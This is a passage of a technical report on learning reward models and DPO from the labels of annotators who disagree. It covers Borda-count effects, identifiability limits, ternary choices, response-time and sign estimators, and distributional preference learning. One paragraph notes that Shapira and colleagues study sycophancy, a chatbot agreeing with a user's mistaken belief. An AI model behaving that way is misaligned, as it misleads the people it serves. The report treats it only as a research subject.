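In these examples, each person always picks the response with the higher utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) lets people sometimes pick the response with the lower utility. It divides the population into types, each with its own reward function, and assumes that each type follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly. Even then, a single Bradley–Terry model generally cannot reproduce the labels of the whole population.

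A single reward model may be unable to match the preferences of a mixed population because its reward gaps have to add up. If it puts response 2 above response 1 by some amount, and 3 above 2 by another, it must put 3 above 1 by the sum. For each pair, the gap that would reproduce the observed share is the log-odds of that share. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people, one with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for the three responses and the other with 1, 2 and 4. Matching the mixed population's shares requires a gap of 1.00 between responses 1 and 2 and a gap of 1.42 between 2 and 3, which sum to 2.42, but it requires a gap of 2.40 between 1 and 3.

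The mismatch is tiny here, but it can be large. In the three-response example, the shares imply gaps of 0.41 between a and b and 2.20 between b and c, or about 2.6 in total, but the share for a and c implies a gap of only 0.41. No single set of scores can match all three gaps, so the fitted scores are a compromise determined by the win equations.

Shapira and colleagues work out how far such a compromise can distort a reward gap. Their subject is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, so they compare the average reward of responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user. Let B be the average log-odds with which people prefer the first group to the second. If a single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the population's shares, the gap in average reward equals B. Otherwise

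$$\text{reward gap} \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where ε is the average error in the model's predicted shares for these pairs, and all the observed and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. The same bound works for two single responses. For a and b in the three-response example, B is 0.41, ε is 0.14 and δ can be 0.4, so the gap must be at least −0.16. The actual gap is −0.15. An average error of 14 points is therefore enough to reverse a preference that 60% of people share.

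### Direct preference optimization

Shirali and colleagues show that the theorem also applies to DPO. Since DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, the same condition on wins holds, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any set of probabilities. So the higher a response's Borda count, the larger the ratio of its probability after training to its probability in the starting model. A response with a high Borda count can still be rare in the trained chatbot if it was very rare in the starting model.

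Shirali and colleagues also locate the step where DPO's derivation fails. To make the most of average reward, the chatbot's probabilities should reflect the average over people of the reward gap between two responses. The labels reflect the average of σ applied to each person's gap. DPO in effect treats these as interchangeable:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta r_u)\big] \approx \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta r_u]\big),$$

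where Δr_u is the gap for a person of type u. If everyone has the same gap, the two sides are equal. But suppose half of the people gain 6 from one response and the other half lose 2. The average gap is 2, which corresponds to a share of 88%. The actual share is 56%, because the first half already choose that response 99.8% of the time and a still larger gain could hardly add to that. A model fitted to the pair infers a gap of 0.23 instead of 2.

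The result was checked by running DPO on a simulated problem with 40 prompts and 40 possible responses arranged in a circle. The simulated population had three equally common types of people. One type's favourite response was ten places before the prompt's own position, another's was at that position, and the third's was ten places after it. The average reward was highest around the two outer positions, but DPO favoured the middle one, and the probabilities it gave to responses largely followed their Borda count ranking.

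Shirali and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data after replacing the labels with those of three simulated types. One type preferred long texts, one preferred short texts, and one preferred texts of medium length. A standard reward model matched the average reward's ranking on 89.6% of test pairs, and a DPO model did so on 67.4%. With training labels on which all three types agreed, the figures were 93.9% and 71.7%. Ignoring the types therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points for both models, and most of DPO's errors had some other cause.

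### The effect of which pairs the developer samples

If some responses appear in comparisons more often than others, the win equations weight each rival by how often it appears. Write D(b) for the probability of drawing response b. The fitted order then follows

$$\mathrm{BC}_D(a) = \sum_b D(b)\, p(a, b).$$

Suppose that in the three-response example the shares of a and b stay equal while the share of c varies. Response b ranks first only when c makes up more than a quarter of the draws. Below that, a ranks first, which agrees with expected utility. The ranking changes even though nobody's preferences do. Unlimited data would not fix this, because the developer would only get a more precise estimate of a quantity other than expected utility.

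Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a much smaller change is enough. Two types, A and B, are equally common, and each follows a Bradley–Terry model with these rewards:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Type A chooses response 1 over response 2 with probability σ(5) = 0.9933, and type B does so with probability σ(−6) = 0.0025. Together they choose response 1 in 49.8% of these comparisons, so response 2 is narrowly preferred. But they choose response 1 over response 3 in 57.5% of comparisons, and response 2 over response 3 in only 52.0%.

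If responses 1 and 2 are sampled equally often, their order depends on how often response 3 is sampled. When response 3 makes up 2% of the draws, response 2 has the higher Borda count, 0.5014 to 0.5005. At 4%, response 1 leads by 0.5020 to 0.5018. The order reverses at about 3.7%. Both margins are so small that a chatbot trained with either mix would treat the two responses almost alike, and a modest number of labels would not be enough to determine the order reliably. When all three responses are sampled equally often, however, response 1 leads by 0.524 to 0.507 despite its lower average reward.

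The learned ranking also depends on how consistently people choose. Shirali and colleagues halve every reward gap inside the logistic function, which makes each type's choices noisier. With equal sampling, response 2 now comes first, in line with average reward. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, so when choices are very noisy, the share of comparisons a response wins rises almost linearly with the reward gap, and the labels preserve more information about how strongly people prefer it. If people always pick their favourite, the labels record only the order of their preferences.

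### Summaries that nobody wanted most

In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of people differ over how long summaries should be. The first type assigns a reward of 4 to long summaries, 1 to medium and 0 to short. The second swaps the rewards for long and short. The third assigns 1 to medium and 0 to the others. The average reward is 1.33 for both short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. Yet medium summaries have the highest Borda count, a result that Shirali and colleagues call mediocrity promotion.

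Medium wins because two of the three types prefer it to short and two prefer it to long, but its lead is very small. The types who mildly prefer medium to short choose it 73% of the time, while the type with a strong preference for short chooses medium less than 5% of the time. As a result, medium beats short in 50.3% of comparisons, and it beats long by the same margin. The Borda counts are 0.502 for medium and 0.499 for each of the others, which corresponds to a fitted reward gap of 0.013.

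If β is 0.1, DPO would multiply the odds of medium against long by about 1.14, while training on the average rewards would multiply the odds of long against medium by about 28. So the main failure in this example is that DPO learns almost no difference between options that differ substantially in average reward. Medium would also lose its lead if the third type made up less than 32.4% of the population instead of a third. The lead would be more robust if everyone always chose the summary they liked better, since medium would then beat each of the others by two to one.

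### Electric cars and other survey questions

To see whether this happens with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one, 5,101 people answered a question about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely", plus an option for people who did not expect to buy a vehicle. Shirali and colleagues split the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who named neither party or refused to say (7%). They estimated each group's reward for each answer by assuming that people choose an answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

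With equal sampling, Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it only second or third. Average reward put "not at all likely" first, which Republicans ranked first and people with no party ranked second. When Shirali and colleagues moved a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others (a total variation distance of 0.2), the Borda count winner changed.

Shirali and colleagues picked this question as an illustration, so it does not show how common the problem is. In an earlier version of their paper, they tested whether changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, while every answer still had some chance of appearing. It could for 306 questions, about 20%, and it could change the top answer for 136, about 9%. In half of the sensitive cases, a distance below 0.23 was enough.

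These figures are indirect evidence about chatbots. Respondents chose one answer from a list rather than comparing pairs, so the pairwise shares come from the assumed model. The three political groups may also hide disagreement within each party. Responses to a prompt differ in many more ways than survey answers do, and developers usually sample them from a language model, which produces some kinds of response far more often than others. Equal sampling is therefore unlikely in practice, and switching language models could change the Borda ranking even if the annotators stayed the same.

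### When compressing extreme utilities is a merit

If the 60% in the three-response example valued a at 1,000 instead of 10, a's expected utility would rise from 6 to 600, but its Borda count would stay at 0.57. Whether this insensitivity is a fault depends on what the 1,000 represents.

The strength of a person's ratings may mean very little, because people use rating scales differently. Averaging raw scores gives more influence to people who spread their ratings widely, whether or not they care more. Under Borda count, everyone's percentiles average one half across the responses, so nobody gains influence by feeling strongly or claiming to. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. For instance, a small group might care intensely that a chatbot repeat a false rumour about their opponents, and under expected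 utility a strong enough wish could outweigh everyone else's mild objection.

In the Pell Grant example, however, the extreme utilities are real, as they are when most people find a response slightly more convenient and a few find it dangerous. Compression hides cases like these, in which a few people have a great deal at stake.

Borda count also doesn't fully prevent exaggeration. It measures the strength of a person's preference between two options, a and b, by how many responses the person ranks between them. If a developer adds fifty near-copies of a mediocre response, people who rank the copies between a and b will appear to have a much stronger preference than people who rank them elsewhere. Shirali and colleagues cite Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who find that current RLHF methods are vulnerable to such near-copies. Annotators can also gain from misreporting their rankings, as voters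 can in a Borda election.

Shirali and colleagues prefer average reward as a goal, but they regard the choice as a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer who wants to discount exaggeration and still protect the poorer students would need to know how much each person gains or loses. Unlimited comparisons generally do not determine these amounts, or even which response has the higher expected utility.

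## What pairwise labels cannot reveal about a population

Suppose everyone gives response a a utility of 0, and people are evenly divided over response b. Two very different populations fit this description:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of b for half the people | 3 | 1 |
| Utility of b for the other half | −1 | −3 |
| Expected utility of b | 1 | −1 |
| Labels that favour b | 50% | 50% |

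If each person always picks the response with the higher utility, half of the labels favour b in both populations, no matter how many a developer collects. But expected utility is higher for b in Population 1 and for a in Population 2. Any method that computes scores from the labels gives the same scores for both populations, so it ranks a and b wrongly in at least one of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues state a general theorem that every deterministic method using only pairwise labels will get the order of responses by expected utility wrong for some population, even with unlimited labels on every pair. In statistical terms, this order is not identifiable from anonymous pairwise labels, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely.

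The same problem arises when the split is uneven. The 80–20 labels in the Pell Grant example would be the same if the well-off majority, rather than the poorer students, had the most at stake. When people always choose by utility, the labels determine the order only if everyone agrees. Knowing who gave each label does not help, because even a complete ranking from every member of Population 1 would show only that half of them put b above a.

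### Noisy choices

As the previous section showed, noisy choices carry some information about how much people care. When choosing between a and b under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values b at 3 picks it 95% of the time, and someone who values it at −1 picks it 27% of the time. About 61% of Population 1's labels would then favour b, compared with 39% of Population 2's.

Even so, this information is not enough in general. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which 70% of people gain 1 from a response and 30% lose a large amount. If the loss is 10, the average is −2.3, yet the response wins 51.2% of comparisons with an alternative worth 0 to everyone. It would win the same share if every person gained 0.047.

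Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels if there are at least two responses and two types of people. Their proof covers every model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the reward gap. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang had already proved the result for the Bradley–Terry model.

The possible loss depends on how consistently people choose. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, cite a bound by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on the ratio between the highest achievable average utility and the average utility of the response that a method selects. In the worst case, a method that uses only pairwise labels has a ratio of at least

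$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}},$$

where s is the factor that multiplies utility gaps inside the logistic function. The bound is about 1.3 when s is 2 and about 5 when s is 10. Consistent annotators, whom developers usually want, therefore make the worst case worse.

### The mix of rankings

Pairwise labels also hide which preferences go together in the same person. Consider two populations that rank three responses from best to worst:

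| | Population 3 | Population 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the people | b, a, c | a, b, c |
| The other half | c, a, b | c, b, a |

In each population, the two halves have opposite rankings, so people split 50–50 on every pair and every response has a Borda count of one half. But in Population 3, response a is everyone's second choice, which might make it a good compromise. In Population 4, half of the people like a best and the other half like it least.

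A developer can tell these populations apart by asking each person to pick the best of the three. Nobody in Population 3 picks a, whereas half of Population 4 does. The developer can also ask each person to compare b with a and b with c, and record which two labels came from the same person. Each person in Population 3 prefers b in both comparisons or in neither, while each person in Population 4 prefers b in exactly one.

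With only three responses, people's first choices and the pairwise shares together determine the whole mix. Anyone who prefers a to b either likes a best or has the ranking c, a, b. If f(a) is the share of people who like a best, then

$$P(c \succ a \succ b) = p(a, b) - f(a).$$

This gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for Population 3 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for Population 4, and the same subtraction works for the other five rankings. The mix of rankings still does not determine expected utilities, since Populations 1 and 2 have the same mix but different expected utilities.

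### One choice among three responses

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies the same problem in a model closer to a real reward model. A response has known features, such as its relevance and style, and its reward for a person is a weighted sum of them. Each person has a different vector of weights, w, and chooses a response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The developer wants to recover the distribution of w across the population.

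One pairwise label per person cannot determine how reward weights are distributed across a population. Suppose half of the people have weights w and the other half have −w. If the reward gap between two options is t for one half, it is −t for the other. The two halves then prefer the first option with probabilities σ(t) and σ(−t), which sum to 1, so every pair splits 50–50 whatever w is.

A third response removes this ambiguity. Let three responses have rewards t, 0 and −t for one half of the people, and −t, 0 and t for the other. Both halves choose the middle response with probability

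$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{t} + e^{-t}},$$

which is 33% when t is 0, 24% when t is 1 and 12% when t is 2. The share of people who choose the middle response therefore shows how strongly the two halves disagree.

The general theorem comes from a 2012 paper in econometrics by Fox and colleagues. It assumes an unlimited number of annotators, each of whom picks a favourite from at least three responses once. They do not have to rank the rest, and the developer does not need to know who they are. The distribution of w is then identifiable if four further conditions hold:

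- Rewards are linear in known features, and choices follow the exponential rule above.
- The features can take any values in some region around zero, so that the data include small differences in every direction.
- People's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.
- All moments of the distribution of w are finite and do not grow too fast (the Carleman condition). Normal, uniform and exponential distributions meet this condition.

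Chidambaram and colleagues also describe a way to use pairwise labels, although their paper's subtitle includes the phrase "the necessity of ternary preferences". A developer could work out one person's weights from that person's choice probabilities on a sufficiently varied set of comparisons, with at least as many comparisons as features. Aouad and colleagues use 2,880 features in their experiment, so each annotator would have to judge at least 2,880 pairs, and a single label per pair gives only a crude estimate of a probability.

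To test the theory, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each annotator chose once, from two or three phrases taken from a personality test, such as "act wild and crazy". An expectation-maximization algorithm then sorted the annotators into groups and trained a language model for each group. The researchers scored each personality using the model that suited it best.

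| Training method | Personality 1 (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Groups, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Groups, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Personalities known, ample data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Training on choices among three phrases raised accuracy for the opposed personalities but slightly lowered it for the third personality. Accuracy stayed well below that of models trained with known personalities in all cases. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of identifiability, because a choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two, which could account for some of the gain.

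### Two linked labels from one annotator

Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to improve DPO's approximation, which uses only the average reward gap. Their correction adds a term for the spread of the gaps:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta r_u)\big] \approx \sigma(\Delta \bar r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \sigma''(\Delta \bar r)\, \mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta r_u),$$

where Δr̄ is the average gap and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. If half of the people gain 3 from a response and half gain 1, the average gap is 2. DPO's approximation gives a share of 88.1%, the corrected one gives 84.1%, and the true share is 84.2%. The correction works less well when people differ widely. In the earlier example of two equal groups with gaps of 6 and −2, the corrected formula gives a share of 24%, about as far from the true 56% as DPO's 88%.

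To use the formula, a developer needs the variance of the gaps. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that minimise an average loss, as most practical ones do, cannot consistently estimate this variance from anonymous labels. Knowing which pairs of labels come from the same person is enough, because a second model can then learn J, the probability that one person makes two particular choices.

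Let q be a person's probability of preferring response 2 to response 1. The developer evaluates J twice for this pair:

- J₁ is the probability of choosing response 2 both times, which equals the average of q².
- J₂ is the probability of choosing response 2 once and response 1 once, in that order, which equals the average of q(1 − q).

The sum J₁ + J₂ is the average of q, so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of q. Repeated labels give the same variance, but here nobody has to judge a pair twice, because J can generalise from people's labels on different pairs. Dividing the variance of q by the square of σ′(Δr̄), the slope of the logistic function at the average gap, gives an approximate variance of the reward gaps.

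Shirali and colleagues tested the correction on their simulated problem with 40 prompts. Unlike ordinary DPO, corrected DPO favoured the two outer positions, where average reward was highest. Doubling the strength of the correction brought the result even closer to the optimum, although nothing in the derivation justifies doubling it. More data would not remove the approximation error.

### A label from every type of annotator

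With more information about the annotators, a developer can recover the average reward exactly. Suppose there are k equally common types, one person of each type labels every pair, and each type follows a Bradley–Terry model. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all k people agree. Because σ(t)/σ(−t) = eᵗ, the odds among these pairs are

$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer response 2})}{P(\text{all prefer response 1})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta r_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta r_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta r_u\Big).$$

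The log-odds equal k times the average gap, so a DPO loss with its reward gap multiplied by k converges to the right answer.

The two types with gaps of 6 and −2 both prefer response 2 in 11.9% of cases and both prefer response 1 in 0.22%. The ratio is e⁴, and dividing its logarithm by the number of types gives the correct average gap of 2. But the two types agree in only 12% of cases, so the developer discards the other 88%. With ten types who are all nearly undecided, the developer would keep only about one pair in 512.

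Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods cannot avoid this waste when there are more than three types. They consider losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models assign to those responses. Any such loss that converges to the best chatbot for average reward must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. To use all the labels, a developer can instead relabel the data with reward scores averaged across types, but this requires training and storing a separate reward model for each type.

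In the Llama-3-8B experiment, the researchers obtained unanimous labels by redrawing the three simulated choices for each pair until they matched. They discarded no pairs, so the gain of about four percentage points does not reflect the effect of losing data. Real annotators with firm and opposite views would never all agree, however often a developer asked them.

### Response times

Echenique and colleagues propose recording how long each annotator takes to choose. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, b or −b. The evidence drifts at a rate v, the person's utility difference between the two responses. A person with a large difference tends to choose sooner. The chance of choosing the first response is σ(2bv), so the choices alone follow a Bradley–Terry model.

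The average response time in this model is b tanh(bv)/v, where v is the utility difference. With b = 0.5, someone with a utility difference of 1 takes 0.23 units of time on average, and someone with a difference of −10 takes 0.05. In the population where 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 10, the minority therefore answers more than four times as fast as the majority. If everyone gained 0.047 instead, the average would be about 0.25 for everyone. The two populations have the same choice shares but very different response times.

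To estimate the average utility difference, Echenique and colleagues code each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. They derive the only smooth weight function for which the expected product equals each person's utility difference v, so the estimate is right on average for any mix of people, even if each anonymous person gives just one label. The weights depend on b, which the researchers estimate from the fastest responses. When utilities are linear in known features, a developer can estimate the average preference vector by regressing the weighted choices on those features.

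In simulations, the error of a Bradley–Terry fit levelled off above zero as the sample grew, even though the researchers gave it the true value of b. The error of the response-time method kept falling. The researchers also tested both methods on an existing dataset in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one up to a year later. The target was the average of separate Bradley–Terry fits for each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the direction estimated by the response-time method had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the target, while the Bradley–Terry fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These similarities correspond to angles of less than 4 degrees and between 6 and 7 degrees. Both methods came close in this simple task, which had only two features.

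The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. A cautious person has a wider boundary and may take longer to choose without having a weaker preference. An annotator may also be slow because the chatbot responses are long. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but they did not test the method on chatbot labels. Standard preference datasets do not record response times, although developers could easily add them.

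### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues use ordinary anonymous labels and change only the loss. Their starting point is a flaw in the Bradley–Terry fit, which gives the least weight to people with the strongest preferences. When utilities are linear and the feature differences between responses are normally distributed, the fit has the same direction as a weighted average of people's preference vectors. A person's weight is the average of σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) over the pairs, where σ is the logistic function and t is that person's utility gap between the two responses. That value is 0.25 for a gap of 0 and about 0.007 for a gap of 5.

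The sign estimator chooses scores that agree with as many labels as possible, regardless of the size of the score gaps. If Y is 1 when the annotator prefers x₁ to x₂ and 0 otherwise, it minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y - 1)\, \mathrm{sign}\big(r(x_1) - r(x_2)\big)\big].$$

In the earlier three-response example, 60% of people prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. If all pairs are sampled equally often, the ranking a, b, c contradicts 30% of the labels and the ranking b, a, c contradicts 37%. The sign estimator therefore puts a first, in line with expected utility, while the Bradley–Terry fit puts b first.

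For this to work in general, the majority on each pair must prefer the response with the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues derive this from a symmetry assumption. Each person's utility gap between x₁ and x₂ is the average gap t plus a personal deviation δ, and the share of labels for x₁ is

$$g(t) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\sigma(t + \delta)\big].$$

If δ and −δ have the same distribution, g(0) is one half. Since g always increases with t, x₁ wins a majority exactly when t is positive.

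In the October 2025 version of the paper, the assumption for general utilities is slightly too weak for this proof. It requires the deviations for each response to be symmetric separately, but the difference between two responses' deviations can still be asymmetric. For example, suppose three equally common types have deviations of −1, 0 and 1 for x₁, and 0, 1 and −1 for x₂. The differences are −1, −1 and 2. If the average utility of x₁ is 0.1 higher than that of x₂, x₁ wins only 49% of comparisons. For linear utilities, Aouad and colleagues assume that the whole vector of deviations is symmetric, which is sufficient.

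Normally distributed tastes, a standard assumption in economics, satisfy the symmetry condition. The lopsided stakes in the Pell Grant example violate it, so the sign estimator would follow the 80% majority and leave the grant out, as a Bradley–Terry fit does.

Under the linear model and further regularity conditions, the error in the estimated direction shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of labels. Halving the error therefore requires about eight times as many labels. Methods that estimate the whole distribution of preferences typically converge more slowly as the number of features grows. Minimising the sign loss exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training.

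The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. With 200,000 labels, the angle between the estimated and true directions was 63 degrees for the Bradley–Terry fit and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from about 13% to just under 8%. A method that first sorted people into two groups also improved on the Bradley–Terry fit, but by less, and it did worse with three or five groups.

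The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can tolerate some violations. But these people differed little. Two people's choice probabilities on the same pair differed by an average of 10 percentage points. The improvement grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences. The version of *The Sign Estimator* accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 adds tests on real human feedback. According to its summary, the method's predictions were more accurate than those of the standard method and several methods that model groups.

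### How an assumption gets around the impossibility theorem

The impossibility theorems apply to methods that must work for every possible population. Proving them requires only two populations that produce the same labels but rank the alternatives in opposite orders by average utility. A method can still succeed if an assumption rules out one member of every such pair.

The sign estimator needs two assumptions for this, symmetry and Bradley–Terry noise. Populations 1 and 2 both satisfy symmetry, since two equal groups always lie at the same distance from their average, and the noise makes their labels differ. Even with noise, the population in which 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 10 produces the same 51.2% share as the one in which everyone gains 0.047. A developer who assumes symmetry can rule out the first population and conclude that the average is positive. If the assumption is false, that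 conclusion may be wrong, and the developer can't detect the error from the labels on that pair.

If utilities are linear, the developer can also distinguish these two populations by testing a milder version of the response, with one tenth of the effect on everyone's utility. In the divided population, 70% gain 0.1 and 30% lose 1, so the milder version wins 44.8% of comparisons, compared with 50.1% in the uniform population. The logistic function is nearly straight for small differences, so the share of wins is about one half plus a quarter of the average utility difference. Under the linear model, anonymous pairwise labels therefore identify the average preference vector if the data include sufficiently similar responses. Aouad and colleagues credit this result to Fox and colleagues, who did not supply a practical estimator.

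Labels on such similar responses split almost evenly. An average gap of 0.1 moves the share from 50% to only 52.5%, so a developer would need about 1,600 labels on the pair for that difference to reach two standard errors. The linear model must also hold between the mild version and the full one. It fails, for instance, if people who don't mind one sentence about a topic strongly object to a page of it.

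## How distributional preference learning works

Distributional preference learning (DPL) uses the same anonymous pairwise labels as a standard reward model, but it estimates a probability distribution over utilities for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed it to help developers find where hidden context affects their data. Pairwise labels alone do not determine how utilities vary across a population, so DPL also assumes a particular form for each distribution and treats a person's utilities for two responses as independent.

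### The mean-and-variance model

In this version, the network takes a prompt and a response as input and outputs two numbers, f₁ and f₂. The mean utility is μ = f₁. The standard deviation is σ = log(1 + exp(f₂)), a formula known as softplus that keeps σ positive. The model then treats a comparison as two random draws, one from each response's normal distribution, and the higher draw wins. The difference between the draws is also normal, so Thurstone's formula gives the predicted probability that an annotator prefers a. The loss for a label that favours a is the negative logarithm of that probability:

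$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right).$$

If every response had the same fixed standard deviation, the model would be an ordinary single-score reward model with normal noise instead of logistic noise.

Suppose the network outputs 1 and 1.85 for response a, and 0.5 and −0.43 for response b. Response a then has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and b has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers a is Φ(0.5/√4.25), or about 0.60. The loss is 0.52 if the annotator chooses a and 0.91 if the annotator chooses b.

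A training step on a label for b lowers the mean of a and raises the mean of b. It also widens both distributions, because that makes the label more probable. A label for a has the opposite effects. Over many labels, the predicted shares come to match the observed ones as closely as the model allows.

In their experiments with language models, Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the last layer of Llama-2-7B, an open model, with one that has two outputs. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each training step used two comparisons.

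### How comparisons determine the spread

A single pair cannot determine the standard deviations, because the 60% share above would also follow if both were 1 and the means differed by 0.34. Estimating them requires comparisons with other responses.

Suppose everyone gives response c a utility of 0 and response d a utility of 2. Response a, with a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2, beats c in 69% of comparisons and d in 31%. If its standard deviation were 0.5, it would beat c in 98% of comparisons and d in 2%. Its average win rate is 50% in both cases, but a wider spread brings the win rates against both weaker and stronger responses closer to 50%.

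The predictions stay the same if every mean shifts by the same amount, or if all the means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same positive number. With m responses, that leaves 2m − 2 unknowns to estimate from m(m − 1)/2 observed shares. Three responses give three shares for four unknowns, so at least four responses have to be compared with one another. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the network has to rely on what it learned from similar responses to other prompts.

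The comparisons also have to include responses with different means. If two means are equal, the formula gives 50% whatever the standard deviations are. An even split is the most disagreement a pair can show, but it gives no information about spread unless other comparisons show that the responses have wide distributions.

### The categorical model

A normal distribution has a single peak, but a population may consist of people who love a response and people who hate it. The categorical version of DPL can represent this. It fixes n evenly spaced utility values, u₁ to uₙ, and the network outputs a probability for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten values from 0 to 1, so the last layer has ten outputs, which a softmax function turns into probabilities that sum to one. The loss for a label that favours a is

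$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} p(u_i \mid a)\, p(u_j \mid b)\, w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_i > u_j \\ 1/2 & \text{if } u_i = u_j \\ 0 & \text{if } u_i < u_j. \end{cases}$$

The double sum adds up the probabilities of all combinations of a utility for a and a utility for b in which a wins. For example, if a has utility 0 with probability 0.4 and utility 1 with probability 0.6, and b is certain to have utility 0.5, the predicted probability that a wins is 0.6.

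The categorical model's loss depends only on which value is higher, so the distances between the ten values do not affect it. The even spacing is a convention. If a developer moved the top value from 1 to 5, every prediction would stay the same, but the means and variances would change.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also added an entropy bonus to stabilise training. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0 when one value has all the probability and log 10, about 2.30, when all ten values are equally likely. The training loss is then the loss above minus κ times the average entropy of the responses' distributions, with κ = 0.1.

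The bonus makes the fitted distributions wider than the labels require. Suppose there are only two responses and everyone prefers a. The model can predict this perfectly by placing a at a single high value and b at a single low one, or by spreading a evenly over the top five values and b evenly over the bottom five. The bonus makes the loss 0.16 lower for the second option. Each response then has a standard deviation of about 0.16, although nobody disagrees. In a real dataset, comparisons with many other responses would limit this effect, but some of the spread in a categorical model may still come from the bonus.

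### Disagreement and lack of data

A response's estimated utility can be uncertain because people disagree about the response or because the reward model was trained on too few labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed DPL to represent only the first kind of uncertainty, which comes from hidden context. They point out that even unlimited data would not necessarily shrink a response's distribution to a single point.

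More labels make the estimate of disagreement more precise, but they don't reduce the disagreement. In population B from earlier in the report, 60% of people always prefer a and 40% always prefer b. The estimated share who prefer b has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 50 labels and about half a point with 10,000.

A small standard deviation from DPL therefore does not guarantee that the model's estimate is reliable. For a text unlike anything in the training data, the network may output a small standard deviation because it generalises badly. To measure uncertainty caused by limited data, a developer needs another method, such as training several models and checking how much their outputs differ.

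The fitted spread also combines different kinds of hidden context. *Selectivity in Probabilistic Causality* (2011) explains that Thurstone used the same general model for one observer who judges pairs repeatedly and for a group of people who each judge every pair once. DPL likewise fits the same distributions to population A, where everyone wavers and chooses option a 60% of the time, and to population B. A large variance can mean that people want different things, that they are inconsistent, or that they applied different criteria.

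### Measuring hidden context in a dataset

For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r², the coefficient of determination from regression. In regression, it is the share of the variation in an outcome that the observed variables explain. For DPL they define

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\sigma(a)^2]},$$

where the variance and the average are over responses drawn uniformly from the set. The numerator measures how much the mean utility differs from one response to another. The second term in the denominator is the average spread within a response, which DPL attributes to hidden context. If hidden context has no effect, r² is 1. A low value suggests that much of the variation in utility comes from something missing from the model's input.

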